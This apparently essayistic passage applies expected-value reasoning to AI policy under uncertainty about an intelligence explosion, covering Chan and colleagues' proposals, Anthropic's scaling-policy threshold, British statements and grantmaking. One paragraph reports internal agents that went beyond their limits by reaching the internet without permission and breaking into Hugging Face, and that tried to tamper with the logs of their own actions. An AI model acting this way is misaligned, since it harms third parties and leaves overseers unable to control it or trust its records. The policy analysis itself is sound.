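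The standard reply to Rudner is that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability of 0.3 has already accepted that the evidence supports 0.3. That is true, but reporting probabilities still separates forecasters' debate about how likely an intelligence explosion is from ministers' debate about what to risk. A writer who says that an explosion *will* happen because the stakes are high confuses the two questions. Readers then can't tell whether the evidence is strong or the writer is being careful, which they need to know before funding anything expensive.

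The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a cheap measure costs 1 and completely averts a loss of 100. If *p* is the probability that the loss would otherwise occur, the measure is worth taking when

p × 100 > 1

so any probability above 1 per cent is enough. An expensive measure that costs 40 and averts the same loss needs a probability above 40 per cent. At 20 per cent, the cheap measure has an expected gain of 19 and the expensive one an expected loss of 20. A government could therefore adopt one and reject the other without deciding whether an explosion is coming.

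These thresholds are for the probability of the loss, not of an explosion. If only half of all explosions would cause the loss, and each measure works only half the time, the cheap measure needs a 4 per cent probability of an explosion. The expensive one would not be worth taking even if an explosion were certain, because it would save only 25 on average. But a measure can do some good without an explosion. If every explosion would cause the loss, and the expensive measure always works and brings a benefit of 20 when no explosion happens, its threshold falls from 40 to 25 per cent.

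### Waiting, and preparing to act

Sometimes it is better to find out more before paying. Suppose the loss has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and a study costing 1 could establish within a year whether it will. The table compares four ways of using the expensive measure.

| Option | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Take the measure now | 10 |
| Do the study first, if the measure works just as well a year later | 29 |
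| Do the study first, if the measure averts only half the loss by then | 4 |
| Do the study first, and spend 5 now to keep the measure fully effective | 24 |

Waiting is valuable as long as the measure still works afterwards. If delay would make it ineffective, a government can often spend a little on preparation, such as drafting the law or training inspectors, so that it can still act later. Preparing first breaks even at a probability of 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for taking the measure at once. This assumes that the study always gives the right answer in time. If the warning came too late in one case out of three, the break-even point would rise to 15 per cent.

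Whether a policy's effects can be reversed also matters. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule after a year, with little lost beyond the effort spent on compliance. It can also lift a pause on research, but that would not reverse the deaths of people who were waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to find. The effects of inaction can be just as permanent if an AI system escapes its developers' control in the meantime.

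The expected loss from acting on a false alarm should also include any harm the action itself might cause. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing research at every company except one it favours. If a measure has a direct loss of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of leading to an abuse that adds a loss of 40, its total expected loss is 3. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but it shows why a measure that would help if every company took it might do harm if only one did.

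### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Applied literally, the same arithmetic can justify almost any measure. Spending $1 to avert a $1 trillion loss is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in a trillion, and an advocate who meets resistance can always describe a bigger loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Nobody can tell whether a probability is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, though the expected benefit is a thousand times larger in the first case. At such tiny probabilities, the measure might also be as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it.

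Ignoring any probability below some cut-off is one response, but it can exclude many small dangers that add up to a larger one. A cut-off of one in ten thousand, for example, would exclude a thousand separate dangers of one in a hundred thousand each, which add up to about 1 per cent.

The worry has little force against modest versions of the claim. The forecasters METR surveyed in 2025 gave median probabilities of 8 and 20 per cent for a threefold acceleration, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. The worry has more force when somebody concedes that runaway growth to a godlike machine is extremely improbable and then multiplies that small probability by the value of every future generation. It can also apply to a single grant, because the danger may be quite likely while the chance that the grant prevents it is minute. A funder should check that it has a real basis for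 its estimate of that chance.

### From "preliminary evidence" to urgent preparation

Chan and colleagues call for urgent preparation, citing what they describe as "preliminary evidence" that an intelligence explosion is possible. They argue that the stakes are high enough, and the time to act may be short enough, for governments to make preparation an urgent priority. Their argument weighs the explosion by its probability, but they never state that probability. News coverage made the claim sound firmer. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported the co-authors as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, although the paper's word is "could". The article later notes that they consider an explosion far from certain.

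Most of their policy argument depends on years of AI progress happening in months, because they expect progress that fast to outrun normal policymaking. They fear that society would have too little time to adapt, that people would lose control of AI systems, and that a company or state with a sudden lead could escape the checks on its power.

They also give reasons why these harms might not follow. AI could become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything. New technologies would still depend on slow experiments and supply chains, and AI might speed up safety research as well. Each of these reasons lowers the chance that an explosion would cause the loss, so an explosion would have to be more likely to justify a costly measure.

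The missing probability matters much more for some of their proposals than for others. The proposals in the table are theirs, but the costs and the last column are rough judgements.

| Proposal | Main cost | When it is worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report standard indicators to governments and auditors | Staff time and some risk of leaks | Even if an explosion is unlikely |
| Governments write emergency plans and run war games | Officials' time | Even if an explosion is unlikely |
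| Outsiders evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally | Delay to every new system | If an explosion is fairly likely, or the systems are already hard to control |
| Companies run some automated research on isolated networks | Slower and less convenient research | If an explosion is fairly likely, or the systems are already hard to control |
| Governments develop ways to pause particular research workloads | Little to prepare, much more to use | Preparing: even if an explosion is unlikely. Using: only on strong evidence |
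| Governments limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period | Delayed benefits and possible abuse | Only if serious harm is otherwise likely |

Outside evaluation and isolated networks already have support that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A government that thinks an explosion very unlikely would still have good reason to want such agents on a more securely isolated network.

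A government that limited capabilities today, by contrast, would give up something like the 40 in the example, and it could not tell from "preliminary evidence" whether the probability of the loss is above 40 per cent. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, rather than impose limits immediately. This corresponds to the last option in the table on waiting. But they don't say what evidence should activate which measure. A government that follows their advice would have to work this out before the evidence arrives, or officials will be arguing about the trigger when they need to use it.

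### A threshold that can be met by expectation

Anthropic has written such a trigger into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company meets the policy's threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the old rate.

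Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' worth of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a combined ninefold increase. At double the rate, the increase in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic's rule requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration. Because Anthropic only has to find AI's role plausible, not prove that AI caused the doubling, the rule makes false alarms more likely but reduces the risk of missing a real warning.

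*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's account changed in the documents for its share sale. On 26 October 2026 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had seen in current ones.

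Cotra had argued four days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress, given METR's finding that the pace had roughly doubled. But on 9 November Anthropic had said, while calling the assessment uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, this doesn't contradict the next day's filing, because the statement was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

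A good argument for counting expectations is that benchmark results appear after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will always respond late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing did not name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration the company expects. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions.

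Anthropic promises fairly modest measures at the threshold. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better efforts to find ways around its own safeguards. Outside experts are to review its reports on these measures.

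Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. It says developers should make a strong argument that nobody, not even the best-funded states or an insider such as the chief executive, could use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Developers should also show that their models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, and allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally.

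An uncertain forecast therefore leads to measures of moderate cost, which the arithmetic supports. But if Anthropic's expectation turns out to be right, the stronger protections will be needed, and no company has promised to adopt them unilaterally, though Anthropic has some commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic's announcement is about acceleration, and an expected doubling is far less than years of progress in months. Anyone who cites it as confirmation that an intelligence explosion has begun is making a much stronger claim than Anthropic did.

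The same expectation also helps to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Salvaggio points out that METR's report appeared shortly before a share sale in which Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. None of this makes the forecast wrong, but a high share price is poor evidence that the loop will close, because investors can sensibly buy shares even if they doubt it. A stake that would multiply more than tenfold on success is worth buying at a 10 per cent chance of success, even if it would otherwise be worthless.

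### The British "tipping point"

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives his reason with two different degrees of certainty. In the summary, Burnham says it looks as if "we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves few or no people, which would be a tipping point. In a later quotation he says, without the "could", that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

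Burnham warns about AI that improves itself without human direction, in ways people may not be able to understand or control. This would require AI to do all of the research, but it wouldn't require progress to accelerate, and the statement doesn't specify how fast such a system would advance.

Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Disclosure, independent checks and better ways to intervene would be useful with or without a tipping point. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*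 (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

The funding depends even less on the claim. A minister who thinks recursive self-improvement is decades away could support both the spending and the government's plan to require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The latest budget set aside £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham justified stronger defences by citing a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, whose speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

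The demand that people *always* keep control is harder to assess. It is easy to declare, but enforcing it might mean banning some kinds of automated research in every country. Such a ban would need much stronger support than a statement that the world could be near a tipping point.

### Grants

Funders face the same uncertainty, and any money they spend on AI risk can't go to other causes. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation Open Philanthropy, explained why it would make AI risk a priority. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and was more confident that it was at least 1 per cent. He defined the term as AI that brings about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was therefore acting on a possibility weighted by its likelihood, and that possibility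 doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad criticizes a more specific argument, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It holds that a rapid intelligence explosion would give one AI system overwhelming abilities and global dominance, that the system would probably have goals that conflict with ours, and that humanity may therefore face an existential catastrophe. If the explosion is improbable, this argument is much weaker, and so is the case for any grant that relies on it.

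Thorstad commends recent attempts to argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion, but says they face three hurdles. If powerful AI arrives slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system could dominate the world. If the systems are also less powerful, proponents must show that they could destroy humanity, not just cause financial disasters or misfire weapons. And if the danger is distant, it may be better to leave the problem to later generations, who will be richer and better informed. Safety research on today's systems might also be useless for their successors, just as safety methods for older rule-based programs might not help with modern AI.

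The argument for postponing action is the weakest of the three in late 2026. It assumes that the danger is far away, which is harder to assume after METR's findings, even though they don't establish an intelligence explosion. The findings leave the other two arguments as strong as before. Faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't show that an AI system could take over the world, so a funder who cites METR's report still has to argue for that separately.

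How much an AI safety grant must reduce risk to match other uses of the money can depend on the probability of an explosion, as an invented example shows. Suppose a foundation could save 1,000 lives for certain through a health charity. An AI safety grant would save as many on average if it lowered the probability of a disaster that kills 100 million people by one in 100,000. If the grant helps only in an explosion, and an explosion has a 30 per cent probability, the grant has to lower the probability of disaster in an explosion by about one in 30,000. If the probability of an explosion is 3 per cent, the required reduction is about one in 3,000.

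A tenfold disagreement about the probability of an explosion changes the effect a grant must have to be worth funding by the same factor. But hardly anyone can say whether a particular grant lowers the risk by one in 3,000, one in 30,000 or not at all. A foundation might learn more by studying what its earlier grants achieved than by refining its forecast.

Someone who doubts an intelligence explosion may still have reason to support a proposal, as Thorstad's discussion of *windfall clauses* shows. In these clauses, an AI company promises to share its profits if they rise above some extreme level. Thorstad thinks they would be among the most important policies of our time if the singularity hypothesis were true. If AI develops more slowly, he considers them still important but less urgent.

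### Resilience without superintelligence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the choice between preparing for superintelligence and defending the world as it is. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than AI, and that this will set the pace of social change. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they considered "normal" technologies even though they transformed the world.

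Medicine is their main example. An enthusiast might say that superintelligence will quickly cure almost every disease. A sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but think the work starts with finding ways to make them faster and more efficient. They are equally critical of people who want to preserve every existing arrangement, and mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

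Nothing in this programme depends on an intelligence explosion happening, but Kapoor and colleagues don't dismiss the possibility. They want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to get early warnings. Their evaluation project ran the NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio cites, and the expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations regularly with better models. If the agents start to succeed, that will be strong evidence, because it will come from people who expected slower progress.

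They also argue that making AI systems safe is only one part of managing AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society will need to withstand misuse that developers don't prevent. They say this resilience is the most neglected defence.

Relying on resilience alone has a real weakness, because institutions change slowly. If an explosion packed five years of progress into a few months, a reform that takes ten years would not be finished in time. This is also a reason to begin the reforms early. Chan and colleagues start from the opposite expectation but also favor starting early, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build and would come too late if governments waited for the explosion to start.

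Their own argument also relies on this kind of bottleneck. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Kapoor and colleagues would conclude that society should remove the bottleneck, and so would anyone who fears an intelligence explosion, because vaccine factories are of little use if they open after the outbreak.

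The two groups would disagree about slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop the ability to limit the pace in case they need it. Whether to develop that ability is a fairly low-stakes decision that a government can make now. The decision to use it depends on the probability of an explosion, which agreement about vaccines does not settle.

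Several measures are worthwhile on either view: independent measurement of what AI can do in research, prompt reporting of incidents, stronger cyber defences, faster production of vaccines and medicines, and public officials who know how to use AI. They all bring some benefit without an intelligence explosion, so even a very low probability of one can be enough to justify them. Suppose extra vaccine capacity costs 10 and is worth 8 in ordinary epidemics if there is no explosion, or 60 if there is one. It is then worth building if the probability of an explosion is above about 4 per cent. A sceptic who puts the probability at 5 per cent and an enthusiast who puts it at 50 should both support it.
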